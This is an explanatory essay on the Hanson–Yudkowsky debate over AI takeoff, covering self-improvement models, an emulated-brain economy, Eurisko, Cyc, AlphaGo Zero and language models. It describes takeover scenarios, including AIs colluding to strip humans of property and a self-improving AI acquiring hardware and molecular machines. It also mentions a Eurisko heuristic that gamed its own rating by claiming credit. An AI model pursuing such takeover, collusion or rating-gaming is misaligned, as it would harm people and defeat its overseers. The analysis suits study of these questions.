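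Hanson answered on 4 December in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", named after the sales forecasts of internet start-ups, which stayed flat and then shot upwards. He imagined a founder who has studied many models of demand. In almost all of them, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster, so the founder asks for a million dollars on the small chance that a fast model is right. Hanson thought investors should refuse, because very few investments of a million dollars have ever returned billions. Explosive growth in many possible models does not make it likely in the real process.

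Hanson added that growth often feeds on itself without accelerating for long. A larger population contains more inventors. Cheaper transport creates larger markets, which support more specialists, some of whom improve transport. The economy contains many such loops, and for most of history they have together produced roughly exponential growth. Hanson saw only three sudden and lasting increases in the growth rate, while dozens of factors had come and gone. He granted in 2013 that an AI's ability to change its own design would be a new factor and might make a difference, but he saw no special reason to expect another such increase from it.

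Yudkowsky pointed out that a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, had achieved the steep growth that hockey-stick business plans promise. He also thought that many causes of diminishing returns in human economies, such as poor incentives and regulation, would not affect a single mind. Hanson replied that diminishing returns have a more basic cause, which is that people make the easiest improvements first.

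Hanson's examples weaken the claim that steady growth would need a remarkable coincidence. Research can get harder about as fast as the resources for it grow, in which case the two effects offset each other. Yudkowsky allowed that growth might look exponential over short periods, because investment moves to wherever returns are highest. But the balance in past economies held while human brains stayed the same, and neither man had data on what happens when brains change.

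### Researchers who run on their own chips

In "Sustained Strong Recursion", a post of 5 December 2008, Yudkowsky responded to readers who had said that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He imagined Intel's engineers with only computers from ten years earlier, or with computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that the time chips took to double in power would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the future ones, because computing power was not the engineers' main limit.

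He then supposed that the researchers were themselves software running on the newest chips. If they received chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would think and work 64 times as fast. This would create a strong feedback loop, because each faster chip would speed up the researchers developing the next one.

Let t be calendar time and y the time the researchers experience. If hardware speed grows exponentially with y, it equals e<sup>y</sup> in suitable units. The researchers' time passes at that speed, so dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. As t approaches C, both y and hardware speed go to infinity.

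Suppose hardware speed doubles with every eighteen months of research. The researchers speed up as they go, so the first doubling takes about thirteen calendar months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Hardware speed reached | Calendar time it takes | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 13 months | 13 months |
| 2nd | 4 times | 6.5 months | 19.5 months |
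| 3rd | 8 times | 3.2 months | 22.7 months |
| 6th | 64 times | 12 days | 25.6 months |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 18 hours | 25.9 months |

The total approaches 26 months, when the formula breaks down. In Yudkowsky's own, rougher description, the researchers moved to faster chips only after each full doubling, so the steps took 18 months, then nine, then four and a half, and the total approached 36 months. He expected physical limits to stop the process short of infinite computation, but at a level far above present computers.

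He also considered a ten-year stall in chip design. The researchers would experience all ten years, but if they were already running at 256 times human speed, only two weeks would pass outside.

The result depends on strong assumptions, most of which Yudkowsky stated. Hardware progress must depend on how long researchers think and experiment, not on calendar time. Past data cannot settle this, because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed. The customers and investors who support the chip industry must also run on the chips, and robots and sensors must speed up at the same rate. The hardware must also be far from its physical limits. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and thought it left out the most interesting possibility, minds that are smarter and not merely faster.

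Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. Leaving out construction time, for example, can change the result considerably. If each new generation of chips needs three months of building work that no amount of thinking can shorten, hardware can double at most once every three months. Growth is then exponential instead of reaching infinity, though still much faster than anything in economic history.

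The two men also disagreed about whether a faster researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones. The simplest growth models use a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. The owner of chips a hundred times faster could run a hundred times as many researchers or make the existing ones a hundred times faster. The owner would choose whichever mix worked best, so the benefit must be at least as large as that of speed alone. Hanson accepted that a model could treat the speed of researchers separately.

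### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that returns need not diminish. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has nearly all the same areas. The two lines separated only about five million years ago, yet only humans build laboratories. The change does not seem to have required a thousand times as much brain or a thousand times as many genes. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus* from its predecessors.

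Natural selection, which works by trial and error, had thus improved brains up to the human level without any sign of slowing down. Yudkowsky saw no reason why an intelligent designer, who can understand why a design works, should hit sharply diminishing returns at the same level. He also observed that four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person, which suggested to him that enlarging a single mind might achieve much more than adding more minds. He was more cautious about whether general intelligence has a critical threshold, saying that the evidence only lightly suggested one because many separate changes could add up over five million years.

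Hanson doubted that a fourfold difference in brain size could rule out diminishing returns. He also questioned whether natural selection had worked at a constant rate. Evolution may have built up a library of useful parts that made later improvements easier to find. If so, better brains could have become harder to find while evolution became better at searching, and the record would still look smooth.

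He attributed human success to culture, which let knowledge that had once died with each individual accumulate, mainly through language. Culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it, so a small change in the ability to pass on knowledge could eventually have an enormous effect. Chimpanzees could not copy what people were doing or take a useful part in it, so the gains went to one species. In the farming and industrial revolutions, by contrast, latecomers could copy the leaders.

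Both explanations fit the evidence that a modest change in the brain had a huge effect, and one case is not enough to decide between them. If the crucial change was the ability to accumulate culture, an AI trained on human writing already has much of the benefit, and there may be no second jump of that size. If the change was a better design for thinking, another modest improvement might have a similar effect.

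### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky combined these arguments into one problem, which he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster processors or better algorithms, each of which may make it more intelligent. The problem is how much intelligence it gains and whether the gains can continue from one round to the next.

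He described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain requires exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work bring a gain equal to their natural logarithm, the AI gains about 6.91 units. Reinvesting those units raises the gain only to 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. People might still build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but earlier scientists would already have made the easy discoveries. Such machines might do too little to be worth their cost.

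In an "intelligence combustion," k is slightly above 1. AIs take over a growing share of the world's mental work, and economic growth gradually becomes much faster, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny share of progress in AI. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 even counting only quick improvements. The first AI to reach this point rewrites its software or obtains far more hardware without waiting for anyone to build new factories. By the time it runs out of quick gains, it can design useful proteins and order them from a laboratory that delivers within three days. It uses them to make molecular machines and then much faster processors.

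The value of k does not settle whether a takeoff is local, because it can describe either one AI or all the world's AIs together. A thousand firms that share their discoveries might reach k above 1 as a group even if each would stall alone. In his closing remarks in 2011, Yudkowsky said that if intelligence consists of many small pieces that different groups develop in different places, each project does only a small part of the work and none can set off its own chain reaction. He did not think intelligence was like that, because the brain seemed to consist of a fairly small number of major systems working together.

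Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's capability would multiply it by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. A gain of ten orders would take about 33 doublings. The twenty orders that Hanson thought the scenario required would take about 66, so the AI would have to keep finding large improvements long after the first twenty. Yudkowsky had in mind a gain of only two to six orders, because he expected human programmers to do much of the early work, and twenty doublings would just cover that. The objection is therefore much stronger against an AI that starts out unimportant than against one that years of human work have already made very capable.

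Several premises of Yudkowsky's argument remain untested. AI companies now publish estimates of how much their models contribute to research, but nobody has measured k, the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, for an AI that redesigns itself without human researchers. Nobody knows either whether k would stay above 1 once the easiest improvements were made, or whether a leading project could keep its improvements from rivals long enough to matter.

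In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post of 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky named some outcomes that would count against his view. He wrote that a self-modifying AI should not climb from stupidity to the level of a very clever person and then stop. He also ruled out an AI whose abilities rise smoothly as its programmers push it to roughly human level, then to the level of a very clever person and then slightly beyond, without it ever understanding its own workings well enough to improve itself rapidly. He thought smooth progress up to the level of an average person was possible but unlikely. The large language models of the 2020s have come closer to this gradual path than he expected, because their developers carried them past most people in many fields before the models could do much AI research of their own.

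## An economy of emulated brains

In Hanson's account, machine intelligence could transform the world within a few years without any machine redesigning itself. Workers would only have to become cheap to copy, and the resulting growth would spread across the whole economy.

### Three eras of growth

He began with the history of economic growth, which he described for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people, doubling about every 250,000 years. After farming began some 10,000 years ago, the farming population doubled about every 900 years. Industry then cut the doubling time of world output to about 15 years.

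| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

Hanson forecast a doubling time of a week to a month on the basis that another jump of this kind would speed up growth between 60 and 250 times. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. In "Wrapping Up", a post of 7 December 2008, he gave a looser range of two or three orders of magnitude, or a doubling time of five days to eight weeks.

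There might be some warning. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of its growth rate first leaving the usual range, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, and Hanson acknowledged that the record becomes more speculative further back. The figures for the older jump depend on population estimates for people who left no records. His dates for the next jump also varied widely. It is already overdue if each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, but it should come around 2075 if the better comparison is the growth of animal brains, which by his count doubled 16 times before humans appeared.

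### What a cheap copy does to wages and growth

Hanson thought that no improvement in a single industry could produce such a jump, because each industry is too small a part of the economy. But about two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so an invention that replaced human workers would affect almost everything.

He expected that invention to be brain emulation, because engineers could copy a mind without understanding how it works. They would scan a brain in enough detail to identify every part of every neuron, then combine the scan with computer models of how each type of part responds to signals. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An employer who needed more engineers could train one emulation and then copy it, instead of waiting for children to grow up and go to university.

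Machines lower the pay of people whose tasks they take over, but they also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised that of car designers. Hanson compared human tasks to land and machine tasks to a rising sea. For most of history the sea has covered a little land at a time, and the land still above water has gained in value. Emulations would be about as good as people at nearly everything, so their arrival would be like the sea reaching a wide, flat plateau. A small further fall in their price would then let them take over most of the remaining human tasks.

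Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate. Companies could make workers as fast as they needed them, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, which had long been falling much faster than the economy grew. A larger economy would also buy more computers and spend more on developing them, so computing would improve faster.

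The emulated workers would gain little. As long as an emulation earned more than its hardware cost, someone could profit by making another copy. The copies would compete until their wages covered only the rent on a tiny body or a share of a computer, plus some energy, cooling and a network connection. Total output would grow very quickly, but the number of workers would grow even faster. Most humans could no longer live on their wages, except perhaps where rich customers insisted on human service. The wealth of people who owned land or shares would grow about as fast as the economy, and Hanson thought even a small holding would support a comfortable life.

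### The arithmetic of the model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he first wrote in 1998, put the argument into a standard growth model. Output Y depends on the general level of technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A L<sup>α</sup> K<sup>β</sup> M<sup>γ</sup>

Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to its input. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and that the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. At first, all labour is human. Once a machine worker costs less than a human one, companies can add labour by buying computers.

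| | Human workers only | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1% | 1% |
| More people and cheaper computers | 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35% = 1.1% | 0.27 × 35% = 9.4% |
| Initial growth | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Divide by | 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 |
| Final growth rate | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The division in the fourth row accounts for reinvestment. Extra output pays for more capital, which produces more output. This loop includes only machines and buildings when workers are people, but it also includes the workers when they are machines, so each initial gain grows to more than four times its size instead of about twice. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, while the number of machine workers doubles in less than eleven months.

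Hanson tried several variations. If customers still want people for a fifth of the labour that people now do, the economy doubles in 27 months instead of 18. In a version where computers and other technology improve with experience of making and using them, machines need to take over only about 4% of labour's share for the doubling time to fall from 16 years to 13 months. If they take over slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. A result so sensitive to one number is a poor basis for a forecast, and Hanson relied mainly on the slower version.

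Even 18 months is far longer than the week to a month that Hanson inferred from history. The model therefore supports the claim that copyable workers would bring unprecedented growth, but not the speed he inferred. His cautious values for the exponents lower the model's growth estimate, while his assumptions that companies could build new capital instantly and that it would never wear out raise it. He later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economy might double every month or so.

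### The race to build the first emulation

In "Emulations Go Foom", a post of 22 November 2008, Hanson considered whether the first company to emulate a brain could take over the world. He thought few investors would back a project that cost a trillion dollars and had a 1% chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try once the cost fell below a billion. Most would fail within a decade, but eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, though perhaps too expensive to be useful.

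The success of the first project to emulate a brain would draw enormous investment into rival projects. Hanson could not imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then look for shortcuts to make its emulation cheaper and start selling copies once they cost less than the workers they could replace. It might earn trillions of dollars, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once had. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, Hanson saw no way for the leader to get so far ahead that it could conquer everyone else.

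Carl Shulman replied that copying is an easy way to build a cartel. A project could scan a few capable people who shared its aims and soon have millions of expert workers who agreed with one another. If a government ran the project, it could test the copies' loyalty exhaustively and regularly return them to a state saved before experience had changed their values. The copies would staff its army and police as well as its laboratories.

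Shulman also thought such a project could improve its emulations very quickly. Let s be the research already done, measured in researcher-years, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate ds/dt = h × e, and e rises as s does. Shulman argued that a large increase in hardware could turn slow progress into an explosion. His equation, however, gives the same curve at a different speed for any fixed amount of hardware, so ten times as much hardware brings the same improvements in a tenth of the time. That could still be enough to get ahead of competitors.

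Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. He argued that a company using an emulation for its own research gives up the rent it could have earned, so it has no special advantage in research. Shulman answered that nobody else can buy such workers at any price until the company starts selling them. The economist James Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed to catch up. Hanson's objection works well once emulations are on the market, but Shulman was concerned with the months before that, and with governments that might never let the company sell.

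### Obedient copies and rebellious ones

The next day Shulman made a more troubling argument in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations". He imagined a server farm with millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all experts in a single programming language. Copies of another programmer, Bob, then learn a new and better language. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and the owner is about to delete them all. Almost every other worker in this economy expects to be deleted the same way before long.

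If the Alices are willing to fight for their lives, they have many potential allies, and the owners of capital are likely to lose their property. If the owners have some way of making millions of workers accept deletion, a government could use the same method to build a perfectly obedient population and take over the world. Hanson's scenario, in which people live peacefully on their investments, seems to require that owners have this control over workers but that no government uses it to take over.

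Hanson answered in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. He also suggested that lenders could promise obsolete workers retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. They could train members of a copy family for different jobs, so that the whole family would not become obsolete at once, or select workers who had never rebelled in simulations. He thought none of this went much further than repossessing cars or checking a job applicant's history. But a government that can run workers through thousands of simulated rebellions, and copy only those who stay loyal, has a far stronger tool than any employer's background check.

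In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition could produce such loyalty even if nobody planned it. He used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save a worker at its most alert, make a fresh copy for every short task and delete each copy afterwards, which might multiply productivity several times. The group could also try thousands of teaching methods on identical copies and keep only the best results. Workers who wanted to survive would resist these practices, but in a market where wages barely cover hardware, more productive groups would soon undercut them.

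This process could leave several rival superorganisms instead of one. Shulman thought they could still combine into a singleton by forming joint inspection teams, with copies from every member group. Each group would regularly return its inspectors to a saved state, so they could not bring home secrets that would help in an attack. He thought a singleton with bad values might rule permanently, but one with good values could stop the competition before it eliminated everything people care about. In a later reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson regarded the paper as an argument for Yudkowsky's expectation that a single mind would soon rule the world.

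### Unopened boxes

Yudkowsky objected to how Hanson modelled minds in "True Sources of Disagreement", a post of 8 December 2008. He complained that Hanson's economy was full of "little black boxes" that resembled people but cost less to make. Hanson let their price fall and their number rise, but never let their brains grow larger or their design improve. Yudkowsky could not believe that the world would go on as an ordinary economy, only faster, once minds could change so much.

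Hanson expected engineers to make emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how the brain works. Yudkowsky also thought that anyone who could remove so much of a brain's workload without driving it insane would know enough to make it more intelligent.

Hanson replied that he had discussed communities of very fast emulations, and that every useful model leaves things out. In "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", he wrote that economists' models are usually so simple that nobody could tell whether the agents in them are people or AIs. Such models could also cover better minds by treating parts of minds as products that companies improve and sell. He and Yudkowsky would still disagree about how easy those improvements are to find and how much each one adds.

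That reply is partly fair, but the 1998 model contains no such products. Hanson's growth figures come from cheaper and more numerous workers of human ability, so they are useful for estimating what copying alone could do but of little use for assessing the change that Yudkowsky expected to matter most.

### Would the AIs leave people their property?

Both men expected people to become a small and unproductive part of the economy, but they disagreed about whether people would survive. Hanson wrote in "Wrapping Up" that strangers cooperate on a huge scale because fighting destroys the things they want, and because property rights and other institutions enforce agreements. He argued that AIs would need such institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that if they killed or robbed people, each AI would have reason to fear being next. He also wanted developers to show that they could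 pay for any harm their AIs did, perhaps through insurance, as he thought owners of pit bulls should.

Yudkowsky had described the opposite outcome four days earlier, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He doubted that AIs would trade skills with one another, but argued that even if they did, people would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. Economists usually answer such worries with the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky pointed out that trade also requires training, supervision and checking for mistakes. A mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would spend the equivalent of months explaining a task, then wait even longer for an answer that was probably wrong.

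That argument shows only that people would lose their jobs, which Hanson already accepted. Yudkowsky then had to explain why they would also lose their property. He thought that AIs with no concern for humans could easily agree to exclude people from the legal system, since every AI would gain. People keep most agreements partly out of honour and habit, whereas AIs could inspect one another's source code and monitor all their investments at once. They could therefore trust one another without protecting anyone else.

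Hanson said he was speaking for most economists in disagreeing with Yudkowsky on this point. He argued that entirely selfish creatures could still run a global economy, though they would spend somewhat more on policing, and that they would find it hard to exterminate one group of owners while keeping everyone else's rights secure. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he had written that wars break out between separate nations and ethnic groups, not between tall and short people, who trade with and marry each other. He thought robots well integrated into human society would likewise be unlikely to turn on it.

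History partly supports both men. Large economies protect many rich people who produce nothing. But Shulman observed, in a comment on "Emulations Go Foom", that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved murdering and dispossessing a minority richer than its neighbours. Those minorities often lived and traded among their attackers, who usually went on enforcing property rights for themselves. A society can evidently take everything from one group without its other institutions collapsing, provided that everyone can easily tell who belongs to the group, and AIs could easily tell which owners were human.

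Hanson made a concession that weakens his position further. In "Two Visions of Heritage", he predicted that future societies would not enforce rules that gave most income to a few "ancients" from the present. He expected them to enforce modest rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, and thought a tiny share of those societies' vast wealth would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would reject the larger claims, and Hanson said he would consider writing about it. If the majority can cancel large claims without endangering its own property, Hanson needs another reason why it would honor the small ones. People who own nothing when the change begins would be even worse off, because they would have no property rights to protect them.

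### The scenario and the record

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The first machines to do a wide range of office work were trained networks, which required no brain scans. Hanson was wrong about which kind of machine would come first, but right about an important part of the economics. A company today spends heavily to train one model, then runs as many copies as its chips allow, and every copy starts with the full training.

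The predicted growth has not happened. In the 1998 paper, Hanson cited his own projection from historical trends, which gave 2025 as the median date for a change to an economy that doubles every one to two years, or grows by 41% to 100% a year. Official statistics for 2026 show world output still growing by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years, and output per hour in rich countries growing by low single-digit percentages. Hanson had warned that the projection was very uncertain, and a median date leaves a 50% chance that the change comes later. Still, the historical pattern has not been a useful guide to timing so far.

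These figures are much weaker evidence against the growth model, in which growth jumps only when machines can replace people in most jobs at lower cost. Today's AI systems match experts at some tasks but still fail at others, and a large part of the economy is physical work that also requires capable robots. In a more detailed version of the model, computers take over one type of job after another. While they do only a few, they have little effect on growth, and wages rise with the economy. Slow growth in 2026 fits an early stage of that version, but it also fits a forecast of no jump at all. The two forecasts differ only once machines do most jobs. Hanson's model then predicts growth of tens of per cent a year, while the wages of anyone who competes with the machines fall as fast as the price of computing.

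## Cyc, AlphaGo Zero and language models: design against accumulated content

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson concluded that he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how powerful architecture is in AI, and how quickly people can find new insights into it. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small modular ones. In a person, the layout of the brain would be architecture, and the words, skills and habits learned over a lifetime would be content. Content included facts, such as the capital of France, and anything else within the architecture that helps a mind direct its attention well.

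Suppose content matters most. Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers who have paying customers, follow common standards and share much of what they build. Their AIs each improve mainly by gaining content, at a speed that depends on how much content already exists. The industry might grow very fast, but a project that left would have to replace everyone else's work by itself.

If architecture matters most, one team might find an insight that makes its AI better at looking for further insights than all the rival teams combined. Hanson said in 2011 that for Yudkowsky to be right, an AI that started with almost no knowledge would have to know more than the rest of the world combined after a few weeks.

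Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. He wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, not about knowing them. He expected a well-designed mind to need so little data that a few programmers could teach it at first and a large store of electronic data would be enough later.

A deep insight doesn't necessarily lead to one system, because it may fit into a short paper that every rival can read. Reliance on accumulated content doesn't necessarily lead to a broad economy either, because a company can keep a huge collection of data to itself.

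In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pointed to several signs that powerful insights were still undiscovered. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a common mechanism. Human reasoning also goes wrong in many known ways, and the invention of science sped up many different fields. Hanson had another explanation for each. Bright people may marry one another, so their children inherit separate abilities together. Some errors may be unavoidable if people are to think quickly and with little effort. Science needed a large enough community of people in contact with one another, and it arrived without any change in their brains. None of this evidence shows how much a single insight would improve an AI, so both men looked at actual programs, especially the work of Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko.

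### Eurisko's fleets

As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how it worked. Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to look for extreme examples of anything interesting. By altering and combining concepts, AM reached the natural numbers, then addition and multiplication, then the primes. After about 200 discoveries it began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good ideas fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they no longer suited the arithmetic AM had reached.

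His next program, Eurisko, stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could change them too. In July 1981 Lenat, who had never played Traveller, entered Eurisko in the game's national championship. Traveller is a war game in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. He gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game and ran it at night through some 10,000 simulated battles. Most of the human players brought about twenty lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost fifty ships and sank nineteen of the opponent's twenty. Lenat won the championship and won again in 1982 under new rules. The organisers then told him that they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

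Lenat helped Eurisko do this. He read the results each morning, encouraged the most promising ideas and removed mistakes. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* includes the objection that even 40% is probably too much, since Lenat was promoting his software. Eurisko's ability to change its own rules also had a drawback. One new heuristic did no useful work. It searched for the concepts with the highest ratings and entered its own name as their creator, so its rating kept rising.

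Yudkowsky thought Eurisko eventually stalled because it lacked insight. Lenat concluded instead that architecture was overrated and that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

### Common sense, entered by hand

In 1984 Lenat launched Cyc to supply the missing knowledge. His staff wrote statements about the world in formal logic, and a program combined them to draw conclusions. For example, it could conclude that Bob is a person from the statements that Bob is an engineer and that engineers are people. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, remarks that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised the idea. Lenat expected the need to enter statements by hand to be temporary. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the writer Yuxi Liu on the plan, which was that Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text and running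 its own experiments once the staff had primed this "knowledge pump".

Hanson defended the project on 1 December 2008 in a post titled "I Heart Cyc". He argued that anyone who considered Eurisko the best self-improving AI ever built, as Yudkowsky did, should take its author's lesson seriously. Earlier researchers had started every project from scratch, while Cyc's staff had built a body of knowledge that no other source matched in size and scope. Even if another architecture worked better, its designers would probably want to import Cyc's knowledge. Hanson admitted that Cyc had so far covered only a small fraction of common sense, so there was little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

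Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed testing an AI by replacing every English name in it with a random string of characters and seeing what it can still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but its statements about Paris or engineers would turn out to be meaningless. He added that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc.

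Hanson thought the test was unfair, because scrambling every word a person spoke or heard would also destroy that person's ability to converse. Computers could already do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do. He thought nobody yet knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was a weak ability that would lead to stronger ones.

Cyc had some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies and give the reasons for each choice. But the takeoff in learning never came. Liu, in *Cyc*, reports that the project produced 30 million rules over four decades, using $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. In 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might still have too little content, or that Lenat had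 chosen the wrong content or format.

Lenat never gave up on explicit knowledge. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), written shortly before he died, argued that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine language models with a system like Cyc, whose reasoning people can check step by step. Part of that proposal has caught on, since language models now write mathematical proofs that a separate logical program checks, though they did not need Cyc's database to do it.

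Yudkowsky was therefore right about Cyc, but its failure is weak evidence against the importance of content. It shows only that writing content by hand as logic does not work.

### Go without human games

Yudkowsky later found a much better example in the board game Go. The first versions of AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned partly from the games of human experts. In October 2017 DeepMind published a new version, AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and random play. Its single neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search used those estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the game's winner, so the next search began with better estimates.

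After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a later version that had beaten top professionals online.

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the result supports his side. DeepMind discarded the tactics and teaching methods people had developed for Go over centuries and got a stronger player. It did this alone, with a simpler design than before and without buying specialised parts from other AI companies. Programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years. Yudkowsky pointed out that this happened without any self-improvement, and that he would have lost money betting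 against such speed. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything by playing itself.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple tools could be superhuman at particular tasks. Computers already sorted lists and fitted statistical models far better than people, using short, general methods. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and doubted it was close to the last one general intelligence would need. In his experience with software, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the detail becomes the main difficulty. As in 2011, he cared about breadth, and he thought progress had been slow when averaged over all the tasks in the economy.

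Hanson had made a similar argument about earlier progress in Go. In *How Different AGI Software*, he compared a general AI to a nation, which does so many things that no single innovation changes its total output much, and a Go program to one firm's product. He asked Yudkowsky's side to collect data on many software projects and show that AI innovations were unusually large and general. The request was reasonable, but it left open whether general intelligence resembles a nation's many separate skills.

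AlphaGo Zero's success also depended on a great deal of computing. In matches it ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, but training took far more. It played 4.9 million training games in three days, with about 0.4 seconds of search for each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that would keep roughly 1,500 such machines busy. DeepMind's lead in the method did not last long. In May 2018 Facebook released a free Go program that followed the published design and beat leading professionals.

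The experiment shows that an AI can do without human content when it can produce its own experience and find out for certain whether it has succeeded. Go allows both, but medicine, law and engineering mostly do not. An AI cannot, for example, work out a drug's side effects by playing against itself. One reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said at the time that they would change their mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

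### What language models inherited

Language models came close to meeting that condition. Most use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. It is a stack of nearly identical layers whose numerical settings determine how the model processes text. Developers train the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and adjust the settings after each batch of text to reduce its errors. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for a model it released at the end of 2024. Later models are larger and have many refinements, but they keep the same basic design.

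In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson both made claims that fit poorly with the later success of language models. Asked whether he was using neural networks, Yudkowsky answered, "I think emphatically not". He compared trying to build AI with huge computers, without understanding intelligence, to hitting the problem with a big rock, though he granted that some of these plans might eventually work. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

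Yudkowsky has since said that reality went even further in his direction than he had argued. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it begins to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improve with more computing power. He has a good case on simplicity, since nobody wrote separate modules for grammar, chemistry and programming in language models, or entered the facts one at a time as Lenat's staff had done.

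Hanson has a good case that AI needs accumulated content. In the same 2008 discussion, he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Every generally capable language model so far has depended on such an inheritance, in the form of a training set of human writing. These models train on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a good design to need little data.

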